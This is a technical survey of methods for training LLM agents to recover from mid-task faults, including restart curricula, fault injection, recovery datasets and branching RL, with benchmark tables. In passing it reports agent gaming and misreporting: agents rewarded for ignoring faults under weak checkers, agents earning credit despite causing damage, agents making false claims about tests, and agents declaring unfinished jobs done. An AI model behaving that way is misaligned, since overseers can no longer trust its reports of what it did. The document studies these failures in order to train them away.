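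This system, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model, solved 64% of very hard Sudokus, compared with 7% for a system trained only on its final answers. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the selection rule, because the better system also learned from a teacher network. The measure is also hard to apply to agents, because a half-finished software project usually has no correct version to compare it with, as a half-filled Sudoku does. Trainers therefore have to estimate difficulty by running several attempts to the end.

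### The capability region

In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from a problem that reverse curricula leave unsolved. As the start moves back, attempts get longer, and a single reward at the end again has to account for many actions. But the agent already knows the later part of each attempt, so it mostly needs to learn how to get there.

They define the capability region of a policy π as

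*C*(π) = {*c* : *p*(*c*) ≥ η},

where *c* is a context (the task and everything that has happened so far), *p*(*c*) is the chance that the policy completes the task from there, and η is a threshold. They set η to 0.6 for ALFWorld and 0.78 for WebShop.

The agent finishes the database task 63% of the time from the state just after step 41, but only 16% of the time from the state just after step 40, so with η = 0.6 only the later state is inside the region. At step 40 the agent is ten steps from the end of the task, but one good decision would take it to a state it can usually finish from. It should be able to learn that decision without the reward being spread over all ten steps.

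The curriculum expands the region in two stages. The reverse stage requires one successful reference trajectory for each training task. It starts the agent near the end of that trajectory and moves the starting point back three steps whenever the estimated success rate reaches η. The forward stage begins when the agent can reliably solve most training tasks from their original starts.

In the forward stage, every attempt begins at the original start. The policy's own actions determine which states it reaches, so it also practises in states outside the reference trajectories.

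Both stages divide each new attempt into a prefix and a suffix. The prefix is the first few actions that the current policy takes after the restart, rather than a replayed piece of an old run, so training can legitimately update those actions. In the reverse stage the prefix is five actions long, enough to cover the three newly added steps and two more. In the forward stage it begins at five actions and grows by three whenever the number of different states the prefixes reach stops changing.

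### Paired advantages

The trainer samples eight prefixes for each starting point and records the endpoint each one reaches. Prefixes with identical actions share an endpoint. The policy then completes the task twice from each distinct endpoint, and these completions are used in two comparisons.

The value of an endpoint *e* is the average reward of its suffixes:

*V*(*e*) = (1 / *N*) × Σⱼ *R*(*e*, *j*), with *N* = 2.

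The left advantage tells the policy whether a prefix led somewhere better than average:

*A*ᴸ(*e*) = *V*(*e*) − (1 / *n*) × Σ *m*(*e*′) × *V*(*e*′),

where *n* is the number of prefixes, *m*(*e*′) is the number that reached endpoint *e*′, and the sum runs over all the distinct endpoints. The right advantage compares a suffix with the others from the same endpoint:

*A*ᴿ(*e*, *j*) = *R*(*e*, *j*) − average reward of the other suffixes from *e*.

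Suppose the database agent restarts just after step 40, the trainer makes the connection fail, and the agent samples four prefixes. In two of them, the agent uses the same commands to reconnect and check which changes went through. In another, it restores a backup made before the script ran, and in the last, it runs the whole script again.

| What the prefix did | Prefixes | Rewards of the two suffixes | Value | Left advantage | Right advantages |
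|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked which changes went through | 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | +0.375 | 0, 0 |
| Restored the backup | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 | +1, −1 |
| Ran the whole script again | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.625 | 0, 0 |

The average value over the four prefixes is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625, and each left advantage is a prefix's value minus this average. Checking the database becomes more likely, and running the script again becomes much less likely. Restoring the backup becomes slightly less likely, but the agent also learns which way of continuing from the backup works.

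For the update, the trainer joins each prefix to one randomly chosen suffix that starts at the prefix's endpoint. It assigns the left advantage to the prefix's actions and the right advantage to the suffix's actions.

Ordinary GRPO would have run four complete attempts. If the one that restored the backup happened to succeed, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, and all three successes would get an advantage of +0.58, so restoring the backup would get as much credit as the check. If that attempt happened to fail, it would get the same negative advantage as running the script again.

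Sharing endpoints also reduces the number of suffixes needed, from eight for four separate prefixes to six for three endpoints. However, two suffixes per endpoint give only a crude estimate of the agent's success rate. If the agent succeeds half the time from an endpoint, the estimate will be 0% a quarter of the time and 100% another quarter of the time.

Du and colleagues recognise shared endpoints by comparing only the actions, which would need to change for random faults. If two prefixes issued the same commands but the connection failed in only one, the method would treat an intact database and a half-changed one as the same endpoint. The trainer would have to compare the outputs too, or make sure that the fault occurs identically in every attempt.

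### What the two stages achieved

The ablation on WebShop, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, gives the clearest evidence because Du and colleagues ran every version themselves. With the reverse stage alone, the agent completed 68.8% of its shopping tasks. Adding the forward stage raised this to 74.7%. Also using paired advantages in the reverse stage raised it to 76.6%, and using them in both stages raised it to 80.2%.

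Some of these gains are small relative to the noise in the evaluation. The final model's score had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across three evaluations, so the 1.9-point gain from paired advantages in the reverse stage could be chance. The total gain of 11.4 points is less likely to be chance, and more than half of it came from the forward stage.

Changes in the number of distinct endpoints may explain why that stage helped. During the reverse stage, the average number per group of eight prefixes fell from 4.08 to 2.21. By the end of the stage, all eight prefixes reached the same endpoint in 46% of groups. The agent had learned one reliable way through each task and rarely tried another. Early in the forward stage, the average rose to 6.68, then later settled at 4.92. Part of the rise may be mechanical, since longer prefixes have more opportunities to differ.

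This narrowing directly reduces the training signal. When every prefix reaches the same endpoint, that endpoint's value equals the group average, so the left advantage is zero. The group then provides a training signal only if its two suffixes have different outcomes. In WebShop, the start moves back when the success rate reaches 78%, and at that rate the two outcomes differ about a third of the time.

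A collapse onto one route is also a concern for late faults, because an agent that always reaches step 40 in the same way practises the broken connection with only one set of files and one history. The forward stage would add variety, but it starts from the beginning, so the agent again has to get through the early steps. In the running example, the prefix would also have to grow from 5 actions to 41, which takes twelve increases of three.

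The full comparison covers two model sizes. The GiGPO method compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts, without restarts.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| Zhang and Yang | 83.0% | 86.0% | 61.0% | 74.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| Du and colleagues | 90.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |

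They measured only the last row themselves and took the other scores from the papers on GiGPO and CRPS, so differences in prompts, context length or evaluation may account for some of the gap. The last row's method also had a successful reference for every training task, which GRPO and GiGPO do not need. With the smaller model, the reverse stage alone reached 68.8% on WebShop. This beat every score they took from those papers, including that of Zhang and Yang's fairly similar method, so either the references were very useful or the set-ups were not quite equivalent.

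In a separate analysis, Du and colleagues compare their method directly with GRPO, using the same starting model and ALFWorld training tasks for both. Toward the end of training, their agent's prefixes reached 94 distinct endpoints per update, against 70 for GRPO. Both suffixes succeeded from 68 of those 94 endpoints, while GRPO reached 56 endpoints where every observed attempt succeeded. Their method also had a higher success rate for the same number of environment steps. The extra suffixes add less work than one might expect because reverse-stage attempts are short and the prefixes share many endpoints.

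These are small models on fairly short tasks. A WebShop attempt has at most 15 turns, so moving the starting point back three steps at a time reaches the beginning in five moves. A coding run of 75 steps would need about 25 moves, and the success rate would have to reach the threshold each time. Srinivasan and colleagues' curriculum did badly on long demonstrations for much the same reason, although its stages were only one step long.

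### Restarting from failing runs

These methods all train an agent to complete tasks, and none of the experiments injects a fault and then tests whether the agent has become better at handling it. A higher score on WebShop or SWE-bench is therefore at most indirect evidence about how well the agent handles late faults. The restart states on a verified successful trajectory are also favourable, because the expert had already dealt with any earlier problem or could still do so.

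*Let It Flow* goes further and removes many faults from training. It reports that the main sources of harmful training runs were temporary failures of outside services and tools with unpredictable results, because the reward then had little to do with what the agent did. It discards any run with such a failure and starts another, and it excludes tasks that depend on unstable services. This makes training more stable, but it could also discard a run in which the database connection dropped at step 41 and the agent repaired the damage perfectly.

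Zhu and colleagues' method, Prefix Sampling, comes closer to practice on faults because it also restarts from runs that failed. It samples eight attempts at a task and treats the group according to the number of successes:

- With one or two successes, it saves a successful run. New attempts begin partway through it, which gives the agent a head start.
- With six or seven successes, it saves a failing run. New attempts begin partway through that one, which gives the agent a handicap.
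- With three to five successes, the group is already informative and needs no restart.
- With none or eight, it discards the group.

A controller adjusts the fraction of the saved run to replay so that the agent succeeds about 50% of the time from the restart state. It does this separately for groups with one, two, six and seven successes. For successful runs, it shortens the replayed part by 5% of the run when the average success rate after a head start rises above 53%, and lengthens it when the rate falls below 47%. As the agent improves, the start moves back toward the beginning, as in a reverse curriculum. For failing runs the adjustment is reversed, so a better agent takes over later, when more may have gone wrong.

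On SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the ordinary method's best score after 66 hours instead of 133. Its own best score was 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for ordinary training. A 32-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary method's best score, within the noise of the evaluation, after 173 hours instead of 268. Each score averages eight evaluations of one trained model, so it is unclear how much a second training run would differ.

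An experiment on maths problems compared head starts alone with head starts plus handicaps. Ordinary training of a 4-billion-parameter model took 211 updates to reach its best training score. This fell to 186 with head starts alone and to 110 with both, so most of the gain depended on including the failing runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these runs teach the model to correct itself. But the handicaps also increased the number of informative groups per update from 72 to 80, and the experiment doesn't show which effect explains the gain.

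The controller regulates the average success rate better than the difficulty of individual starting points. In the maths experiment, the average success rate from replayed states was within two percentage points of 50% for all four kinds of group. Yet 27% of the groups had eight identical outcomes, compared with the fewer than 1% expected if every state had a 50% chance of success. Many starting points were evidently much too easy or much too hard, and they cancelled out in the average.

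Prefix Sampling also doesn't identify the step where a run went wrong. Suppose the database agent usually succeeds, but in its one failing attempt it ran the whole script again at step 41. If the trainer replays half of that run, the new attempts begin at step 25, before anything has gone wrong. If it replays 80%, they begin just before the mistake, and the agent practices responding to the fault if the connection fails again. If it replays 85%, they begin just after the mistake, and the agent practices repairing a bad response. Since the controller uses one fraction for all the failing runs in a category, it is largely luck which kind of practice the agent gets. And at the database agent's original success rate of 2%, Prefix Sampling would discard most groups before it could restart from any of their runs.

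## Practising recovery from faulty mid-task states

A trainer who wants eight attempts at repairing the half-changed database can't rely on Prefix Sampling, which would produce that situation only by luck. Setting it up on purpose takes six steps:

1. Choose a saved state.
2. Introduce a fault there, or pick a state from a failed run that already contains one.
3. Check that the task fails if the agent ignores the fault, and that it can still succeed if the agent deals with it.
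4. Run a group of continuations from the state without announcing the fault.
5. Score each continuation by the outcome of the whole task.
6. Move the fault or the restart point as the agent improves.

### The six steps on the database task

The restart state is the snapshot from just after step 40, when the database is still intact. Suppose the script has to change 1,000 customer records. The trainer routes the script's database connection through a small relay program, which drops the connection after 500 records and then works normally. When the agent runs the script at step 41, it gets an error message and a database with only half the records changed, but it can reconnect.

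Before training, the trainer runs two scripted continuations. One ignores the error and carries on as if the script had finished, and it should score 0. If the checker tests only the application's code, this continuation will score 1, and training would reward agents for ignoring the fault. The other reconnects, changes the 500 remaining records and finishes the job. It should score 1, showing that the task is still possible.

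The agent's own attempts are a poor substitute for that proof. An agent with a 16% chance of success from this state will fail all eight of eight attempts about a quarter of the time, even though nothing is wrong with the state.

The trainer then runs eight continuations. Each starts with the original instructions and the record of the first forty steps, with no hint that the next command will fail. On average, one or two succeed. The checker tests only the final application and database, so an agent that restores a backup and runs the script again can also succeed.

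Once the agent repairs the database almost every time, nearly all the attempts in each group succeed, and the trainer has to change the fault or the restart point. Dropping the connection after 20 records, or during a different command, keeps the agent from learning that the connection always fails halfway through this script. Moving the restart point back to step 35 makes the agent reach the script by its own route. If the fault is an earlier mistake by the agent, the trainer can also move the restart point forward, so that the agent takes over after more work has been built on the mistake.

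Trainers can use measured success rates to choose how far to move the starting point. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) does this for written problems that a model almost always solves. It takes one of the model's wrong solutions, cuts it at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer from each cut. Training starts from the cut whose success rate is closest to 50%. Unlike the controller in Prefix Sampling, this method sets the difficulty of each problem separately. It would take a lot of compute for an agent, since eight attempts from each of nine cuts come to 72 continuations before training begins.

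In an unfamiliar task, the trainer may not know which state to start from. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, search successful runs of desktop agents for fragile states, where the agent could easily have gone wrong. At each state, they have the agent propose several next actions and use another model to judge them. If *r* is the share of correct proposals, the state's score is

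(1 − *r*) + *c* × √(ln(*V*ₚ + 1) / (*V* + 1)),

where *V* is the number of times they have already branched from this state, *V*ₚ is the same count for the state before it, and *c* sets how strongly to favour neglected states. In the running example, a routine step with 95% correct proposals gets 0.05 from the first term. The moment after the connection breaks, with 25% correct, gets 0.75.

### Injecting faults that count

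Corrupting a successful run does not always make it fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, deal with this by rerunning the task after each injection. They pick a few steps of a successful run at random and replace the action at one of them with a corrupted version. They then run the rest of the task again. If τ is the original run, *t* the chosen step and *ã*ₜ the corrupted action, the new run is

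τ̃ = *R*(τ, *t*, *ã*ₜ), kept only if Ω(τ̃) = 0,

where *R* makes the replacement and reruns everything after it, and Ω is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the new run succeeds, they try the next chosen step. If it fails, they record step *t* as the cause.

Zhang and colleagues use these runs to train a model that diagnoses other agents' failures, but they could also supply restart states. In a successful database run, the injection might replace "change the remaining records" with "run the whole script again". The state just after that action contains a mistake whose location and type the trainer already knows.

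However, a single rerun is weak evidence. The database agent fails 37% of the time even after it has dealt with the broken connection properly, so a harmless change at that point would look like the cause of a failure just as often. Requiring three failures out of three reruns would cut this rate to 5%. The filter also accepts damage that nobody could repair, such as the deletion of the only copy of the customer records.

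Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Replan for Error Recovery*, rule out irreparable damage by designing each error together with its remedy. Their agent controls a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. For each task, a language model writes one sequence of actions:

*a*₀, …, *a*ₖ, error, recovery, *a*ₖ₊₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁.

The researchers run the whole sequence in the simulator and discard the task if the sequence fails. Otherwise, the snapshot taken just after the error becomes a restart state from which at least one repair is known to work.

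The checker must also detect the damage. Hu and colleagues tested this on office workflows for which they knew the correct value at every point. They changed one value at a time, such as by moving a date by a week or leaving out a fee, and then ran the rest of the workflow. In 33% of 17,857 such tests, none of their checks detected any effect, so an agent that ignored the fault would still get full marks. They kept only workflows in which the checks caught at least half of the changes.

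### Injected faults or the agent's own mistakes

Injection is the obvious choice for faults that come from outside the agent. Real servers fail rarely and unpredictably, but a trainer can make a simulated server fail at exactly step 41 as often as necessary. *PALADIN* (2025) injects seven classes of tool failure into recorded runs, and a stronger model, GPT-5, writes the recovery from each one.

Injected versions of the agent's own mistakes are less realistic. Designers tend to inject errors that are easy to describe, such as clicking the wrong button, and these are also easy to notice. Hu and colleagues labelled the root causes of 619 real failures by six computer-use agents and of a sample from GUI-Reflection, a training set with injected errors. Wrong clicks, typing errors and similar slips caused 71% of the injected failures but 19% of the real ones. Planning or perception errors caused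 57% of the real failures. For example, one agent counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, and ordered nine trophies.

The real mistakes also stayed hidden for longer. In GUI-Reflection, every error is visible at the step where it happens. In the real failures, errors surfaced a median of 17 steps after their cause, and 78% surfaced at least three steps after it. In 60% of the runs where an error surfaced, it did so only at the last step, so the length of the delay often depends on when the agent stopped.

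Bu and colleagues tested whether the source of the mistakes affects training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples, mostly ordinary steps from human demonstrations, and varied only whether the set included examples of recovery and where those came from. The model completed 10.4% of tasks after an error when trained with no recovery examples, 11.5% when 10,000 of the examples showed people recovering from their own slips, and 19.5% when those 10,000 showed recoveries from agents' mistakes instead. The recoveries also came from different sources, so better repairs may explain part of the gap. The experiment did not include injected errors.

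The drawback of real failures is that someone has to find out what went wrong. AgenTracer does this by trial and error. Starting from the first step of a failed run, a model that has seen the correct answer proposes a better action, and the system reruns the rest of the task. If the rerun still fails, the system moves on to the next step. It treats the first step whose correction leads to success as the cause of the failure.

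This search can easily misplace a late fault. Suppose the database agent failed at step 41 because it ran the whole script again. Each rerun from an earlier step gives the agent only a 2% to 16% chance of handling the broken connection correctly, but the search tries forty earlier steps before it reaches the right one. With one rerun per step, a lucky success would lead the search to wrongly identify an earlier step as the fault about 94% of the time. Comparing success rates over several reruns, as Rollback does to find crucial chunks, would avoid most of these errors but require far more reruns.

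### From failed runs to training examples

Hu and colleagues avoid the search by using tasks with known intermediate values. Their system, ReRail, produced the CUA-Recovery test set and a matching training set, both published in October 2026. The agents work on a simulated personal computer with 17 applications, including banking, mail and calendar.

ReRail first makes existing tasks longer. It turns each task into an executable graph of operations, and joins two tasks when the result of one can replace a value given in the other's instructions. An agent that was previously told an amount now has to look it up, and a mistake in the lookup can spread to everything that depends on it. This produced 477 workflows, each typically made from three original tasks. Executing the graph gives the correct value at every point.

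Six agents then attempt the workflows. When one fails, ReRail compares its run with the correct values to find the root cause, defined as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task could still have succeeded. It repairs unrelated earlier mistakes so that the run contains only one root cause, then replays the run to points 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps after the root cause. It keeps a state only if the replay matches the original recording.

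For the training set, ReRail needs a successful recovery from each faulty state. The model being trained, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, almost never manages one unaided, so it gets hints that become more specific as it fails. Suppose the database agent's mistake was to run the whole script again at step 42:

- The first hint names step 42 as the mistake.
- After eight failed attempts, the next hint adds the evidence, such as a log showing that some records had already been changed.
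- After eight more, the hint also identifies the affected records.
- If another eight attempts fail, a stronger teacher model gets one try with the same hint.

ReRail keeps the first continuation that passes the final check. It then removes the hint from the example, along with anything in the continuation that gives the hint away. The resulting training example shows the faulty history followed by an agent that appears to notice the problem on its own.

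The result was 8,577 recovery trajectories from 377 workflows, with an average length of 60 steps. Hu and colleagues list 3,350 attempts by the teacher, so at least 61% of the recoveries came from the model itself. (Many of the faulty histories came from other agents, which can create problems of its own.)

The test set contains 2,250 faulty states from the other 100 workflows, all checked by people. The agent takes over without a warning and has up to 100 more steps to finish the task.

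### What training on recoveries achieved

Hu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the recorded recovery when given the faulty history. During training, the model does not make its own attempts or receive rewards for them. To separate the effect of recoveries from the effect of extra practice on similar work, they trained a second copy on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows.

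| Training data | Noticed the inherited error | Partial credit after taking over | Completed MyPCBench tasks from a clean start | Completed Odysseys tasks from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The original tasks for the workflows came from MyPCBench, and Odysseys consists of tasks on live websites that the training did not cover. In the completion figures, a task counts as complete if the agent finishes it in at least one of three attempts.

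Training on recoveries worked better than training on successful runs on every measure, including tasks that began with no fault. This makes sense, because an agent that starts cleanly soon makes its own mistakes, and Zhao and colleagues found that most successful coding runs had recovered from at least one mistake. However, the two training sets may differ in other ways, since every recovery starts from a workflow that some agent had failed, while successful runs probably come more often from easier workflows.

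After training on recoveries, the model improved much more at noticing errors than at repairing them. The next table gives results on the base model's own failures, before and after this training.

| Steps between root cause and takeover | Noticed the error | Partial credit | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8% → 41.5% | 8.4% → 14.3% | 1.2% → 4.7% |
| 5 | 21.4% → 37.0% | 6.5% → 18.5% | 0% → 3.5% |
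| 10 | 23.9% → 38.6% | 4.2% → 17.4% | 0% → 2.7% |
| 15 | 18.5% → 34.2% | 2.1% → 18.1% | 0% → 1.8% |
| 20 | 14.3% → 30.8% | 4.6% → 13.8% | 0% → 0% |
| 25 | 15.6% → 29.0% | 3.9% → 14.3% | 0% → 0% |

The completion figures are based on very few completed tasks. The table covers 571 states, of which about 150 are at depth 0 if they are distributed across depths like the whole test set. The 4.7% completion rate there would then mean about seven states, compared with two before training. The rows also contain different failures, because a run is included at depth 25 only if it continued that long without the error becoming obvious.

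Runs in which the agent recognised the inherited error succeeded only slightly more often than the others (15.6% versus 12.2%, averaged over the six original agents). Agents often identified a problem but repaired only part of the damage, or none of it. The measure of recognition covers only the agent's first three pieces of reasoning after taking over, so an agent that noticed the error later counts as unaware.

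Stronger agents were not reliably better at noticing their own mistakes. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of MyPCBench tasks from a clean start but recognised only 8% to 19% of the errors in its own failed runs, depending on the depth. OpenCUA-72B completed only 5.1% from a clean start and recognised 14% to 26%. Each agent faced its own failures, so a strong agent's test consists of the mistakes it could not avoid or catch the first time. GPT 5.5 had the highest completion rate at any depth, 25.5%, but it failed so rarely that its results cover only 69 states across all six depths.

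The trained model could also repair other agents' failures. At depth 0, it completed 16.6% of the tasks that Kimi-K3 had failed, while Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%. On tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, the trained model completed 12.7% and EvoCUA-32B completed 6.4%. Its lead over Kimi-K3 lasted to depth 10 and its lead over EvoCUA-32B to depth 15. Some of this advantage may come from using a different agent that doesn't share the original's weaknesses. Isolating the effect of training would also require the untrained model's score on the same states.

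### How much recovery to include

Too much practice on faults can make an agent second-guess correct work. In experiments by Bu and colleagues, the model trained on the best mixture, which had 10% recovery examples, completed 21.4% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld. With 30% recovery examples, it completed 14.8%, less than with none. Even their final agents sometimes wasted steps reconsidering correct work.

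Hu and colleagues trained only on recoveries and still improved performance from a clean start. Their result probably differs from Bu and colleagues' because the two groups define an example differently. Bu and colleagues count single steps in which the agent reflects on an error, while a recovery in CUA-Recovery continues to the end of the task and so includes much ordinary work. For the database agent, this favours episodes that run to step 50 over short exercises that stop once the records are repaired. The trainer should also leave the connection working in some episodes.

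### Reinforcement learning from faulty states

An agent fine-tuned on recoveries sees only one good repair for each state, whereas reinforcement learning would compare several of the agent's own attempts. Bu and colleagues, who also used supervised fine-tuning, list reinforcement learning as future work, but other researchers have tried it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning already teaches some recovery. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 191 partial runs, each containing a failed tool call, to compare a model before and after such training. After training, the model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, up from 27.2%. Failed calls are probably common enough in ordinary training that the agent practises correcting them without restarts.

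Ordinary practice may teach an agent nothing about correcting rarer errors. After supervised training, Wang and colleagues' robot agent corrected 42.5% of the constructed errors. Reinforcement learning without error states raised its overall success rate from 19.0% to 25.0%, but it then corrected only 39.1% of the errors. When some training episodes started from error states, it corrected 65.5%, and its overall success rate reached 34.1%.

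About 70% of the gain in recovery came from one kind of error, in which the arm blocks the camera's view. The remedy is always to move the arm back to its resting position. The agent completed the task without a further error from only 22.2% of the error states.

The results of these experiments depend heavily on how the agent is scored. Wang and colleagues reward progress after every action and subtract a penalty for misplaced objects and other damage. Without the penalty, the agent completed only 2.8% of all tasks without an error, down from 20.9%, because actions that caused damage could still earn credit for progress. A terminal reward avoids that problem only if the final check covers the damage.

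*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full procedure for language-model agents. Its agent works in a terminal and practises from states saved from its own recent failures. When a group of 16 attempts at a task includes at least one failure, the trainer keeps the full history of one failed attempt and a snapshot of its final sandbox, taken before the tests run so that they can't alter it. Later, 16 new attempts start from that state, and GRPO compares their outcomes as usual. The trainer queues saved failures, using the newest first and discarding the oldest, because the agent may no longer make the mistakes it made earlier in training. Each update uses eight groups that start from the beginning of a task and two that start from failures.

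| Training of the 9-billion-parameter model | Solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's recoveries | 25.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.0% |
| GRPO with restarts from failures | 34.8% |

The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the restarts account for a gain of about six tasks over ordinary GRPO. The trained agent also recovered more often from each of the five kinds of error that Xie and colleagues examined. However, for every kind except misused commands, it still recovered from no more than 32% of errors.

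Their method differs from the six steps in an important way, because the prompt tells the agent that its previous attempt failed, though not where. If the database agent ran the whole script again and declared the job done at step 50, its practice would begin after step 50, with a message that something in those fifty steps was wrong. It would learn to find and repair the damage, but not to suspect damage without a warning. The warning matters less for the broken connection itself, since the error message already reveals the fault.

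*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that needs no sandbox. When the agent makes a faulty tool call during training, the method adds an error message to the conversation and samples several new responses from there. For calls that are well formed but wrong, another language model writes the message. This second model sees the correct call but must not reveal it, and human reviewers found that 96% of its messages complied. Training this way raised an 8-billion-parameter model's recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. The method suits errors that a message can describe, but not faults that the agent has to inspect directly, such as 500 changed records.

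A trainer can also restart an episode just before a mistake, so that the agent practises avoiding it. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a small terminal agent on 2,017 tasks and used stronger models to flag its wrong steps, correct them and sort them by type. Eight types, such as false claims about tests, made up 52% of the 12,746 wrong steps. Training episodes then began just before one of these mistakes, and earned a reward only if the final tests passed and a judge confirmed that the agent had avoided the mistake.

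On new examples, the trained agent made these mistakes 43% to 57% less often. Starting from the selected states contributed 7.9 points to its score of 51.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of terminal tasks. For the database agent, this practice would begin after the connection failed but before the agent reran the whole script. It would not teach the agent to undo the damage from a second run.

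Tian and colleagues rebuilt each state by replaying commands, and kept it only if every output matched the recording exactly. Only 219 of 640 states passed. This check keeps mismatched sandboxes out of training, but it also removes states that depend on timing, chance or the network, such as those caused by a dropped connection. Like the other reinforcement learning experiments covered here, theirs selects practice states by the kind of mistake or the outcome of the run, rather than by how late in the task the fault occurs.

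## Whether late faults teach more than early ones

A trainer with a limited budget has to choose where in a task to put the faults. Late faults could be the better choice for three separate reasons. The final reward may reflect more clearly how well the agent responded, late faults may decide the outcome of more tasks, and what the agent learns from them may carry over better to other faults and other points in a task.

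### Comparing actions from the same state

The main theoretical argument for late practice comes from Branching Policy Optimization (BPO), the method of He and colleagues. GRPO compares whole attempts, which may have diverged at the first step. BPO compares continuations that share everything up to the decision being judged. For each task, it works as follows:

1. The agent makes one complete attempt, called the backbone.
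2. The trainer measures how uncertain the agent was at each step, using the entropy of its next-action probabilities, −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*). This is 0 if the agent is sure of its next action and about 1.39 if it is torn equally between four.
3. The trainer picks the *M* most uncertain steps as branch points, keeping them at least 64 tokens apart.
4. The trainer restores the sandbox to each branch point, and the agent continues from there to the end *K* − 1 more times. Together with the backbone, this gives *K* siblings.
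5. The trainer compares the siblings' rewards and updates the policy.

The comparison uses a leave-one-out advantage:

advantage of sibling *k* = reward of sibling *k* − average reward of the other *K* − 1 siblings.

Suppose four siblings branch just after the database connection breaks and only one repairs the damage. Its advantage estimate is 1 − 0 = +1, and the estimate for each of the others is 0 − ⅓ = −⅓. Averaged over many such groups, this estimate equals the true advantage of the chosen action.

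He and colleagues also prove that it is less noisy than comparing whole attempts. Let *G* be the final reward and *V*(*s*ₜ) the agent's chance of success from the state at step *t*. The variance of the reward splits into two parts:

Var(*G*) = E[Var(*G* | *s*ₜ)] + Var(*V*(*s*ₜ)).

The first part is the variation among continuations from the same state. The second exists because some prefixes leave the agent in a better position than others. Independent attempts contain both parts, but siblings share a prefix, so the second part drops out. Subtracting the average of *K* − 1 other rewards multiplies whatever variance remains by 1 + 1/(*K* − 1), or *K*/(*K* − 1). Branching therefore lowers the variance of the advantage by

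*K*/(*K* − 1) × Var(*V*(*s*ₜ)).

In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, BPO did better than both GRPO and VinePPO. VinePPO also runs continuations from mid-task states, but it spreads them evenly and uses them to estimate each state's value.

| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 51.3% | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| GRPO | 62.1% | 60.5% | 24.0% |
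| VinePPO | 63.5% | 61.2% | 25.1% |
| BPO | 67.8% | 66.4% | 29.8% |

Each score is the average of three training runs, with a standard deviation between 1.0 and 2.3 points. In their usual settings, BPO produces 13 rewards per task and GRPO produces eight, but He and colleagues say they corrected for this. The difference would explain little even without the correction, since training with 13 unbranched attempts scored only 62.4% on WebShop.

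The gradient, which determines each update, had 42% to 58% as much variance under BPO as under GRPO. BPO reached GRPO's final performance after about 1,840 updates instead of 3,000. On SWE-bench, the share of training steps with a usable advantage rose from 71% to 94%.

### Less noise is not the same as more signal

He et al. derive a corollary from their theorem under the heading "Deeper branches help more". When siblings branch later in the task, their shared prefix accounts for more of the variance, so the comparison between them is less noisy.

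The corollary doesn't account for whether the agent can still practise on the fault. For the database agent, branching just after step 40 would remove 14% of the variance, and branching one step later would remove 62%. The corollary therefore favours the later starting point, but by then the agent has already responded to the broken connection, so it gets no practice on the fault.

The theorem also averages over every prefix, including those that have already gone wrong. By step 40, 87% of this agent's attempts are off course, and all siblings that branch from them score 0. These groups have no variance, so they provide none of the training signal GRPO needs. If the trainer restarts only from a state where the agent is still on course, the rewards vary almost seven times as much as they do from the original start.

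A better measure is how much of the variation comes from the choice itself. If *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*) is the chance of success after taking action *a*, the variance among siblings splits again:

Var(*G* | *s*ₜ) = Var(*Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*)) + E[Var(*G* | *s*ₜ, *a*)].

The first term is the signal, the difference the action makes. The second is luck in later steps. The table gives the signal's share for the database agent, assuming any wrong choice makes the task fail.

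| Decision | Agent chooses correctly | Correct choice ends in success | Share of variance due to this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 95% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Step 21 | 95% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Step 41 (broken connection) | 25% | 63% | 56% |
| Step 42 | 95% | 66% | 9% |
| Step 50 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Among the routine steps, the signal becomes clearer with depth, because fewer later mistakes can hide the effect of a good choice. The agent would need to get step 1 right about 47 times to see one success. But step 41 has a far larger share than step 42, because the agent finds step 41 much harder. The signal at step 50 is perfectly clear but seldom appears, because in two thirds of groups of eight, no attempt goes wrong there.

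The choice of action can also stop affecting the reward near the end of a task. If step 50 only writes a closing summary that the checker ignores, all siblings branched from that step get the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from the deepest branch point in the task.

The ablations in the BPO experiments are consistent with this. On WebShop, branching at the most uncertain steps scored 67.8%, against 65.2% for evenly spaced steps, 64.5% for random ones and 60.8% for the least uncertain. A version that used a separate network to find the steps where outcomes differed most reached 68.4%. Choosing decisions that matter therefore raised the score by several points, but none of the ablations varied depth, so the effect of choosing deep decisions is unknown.

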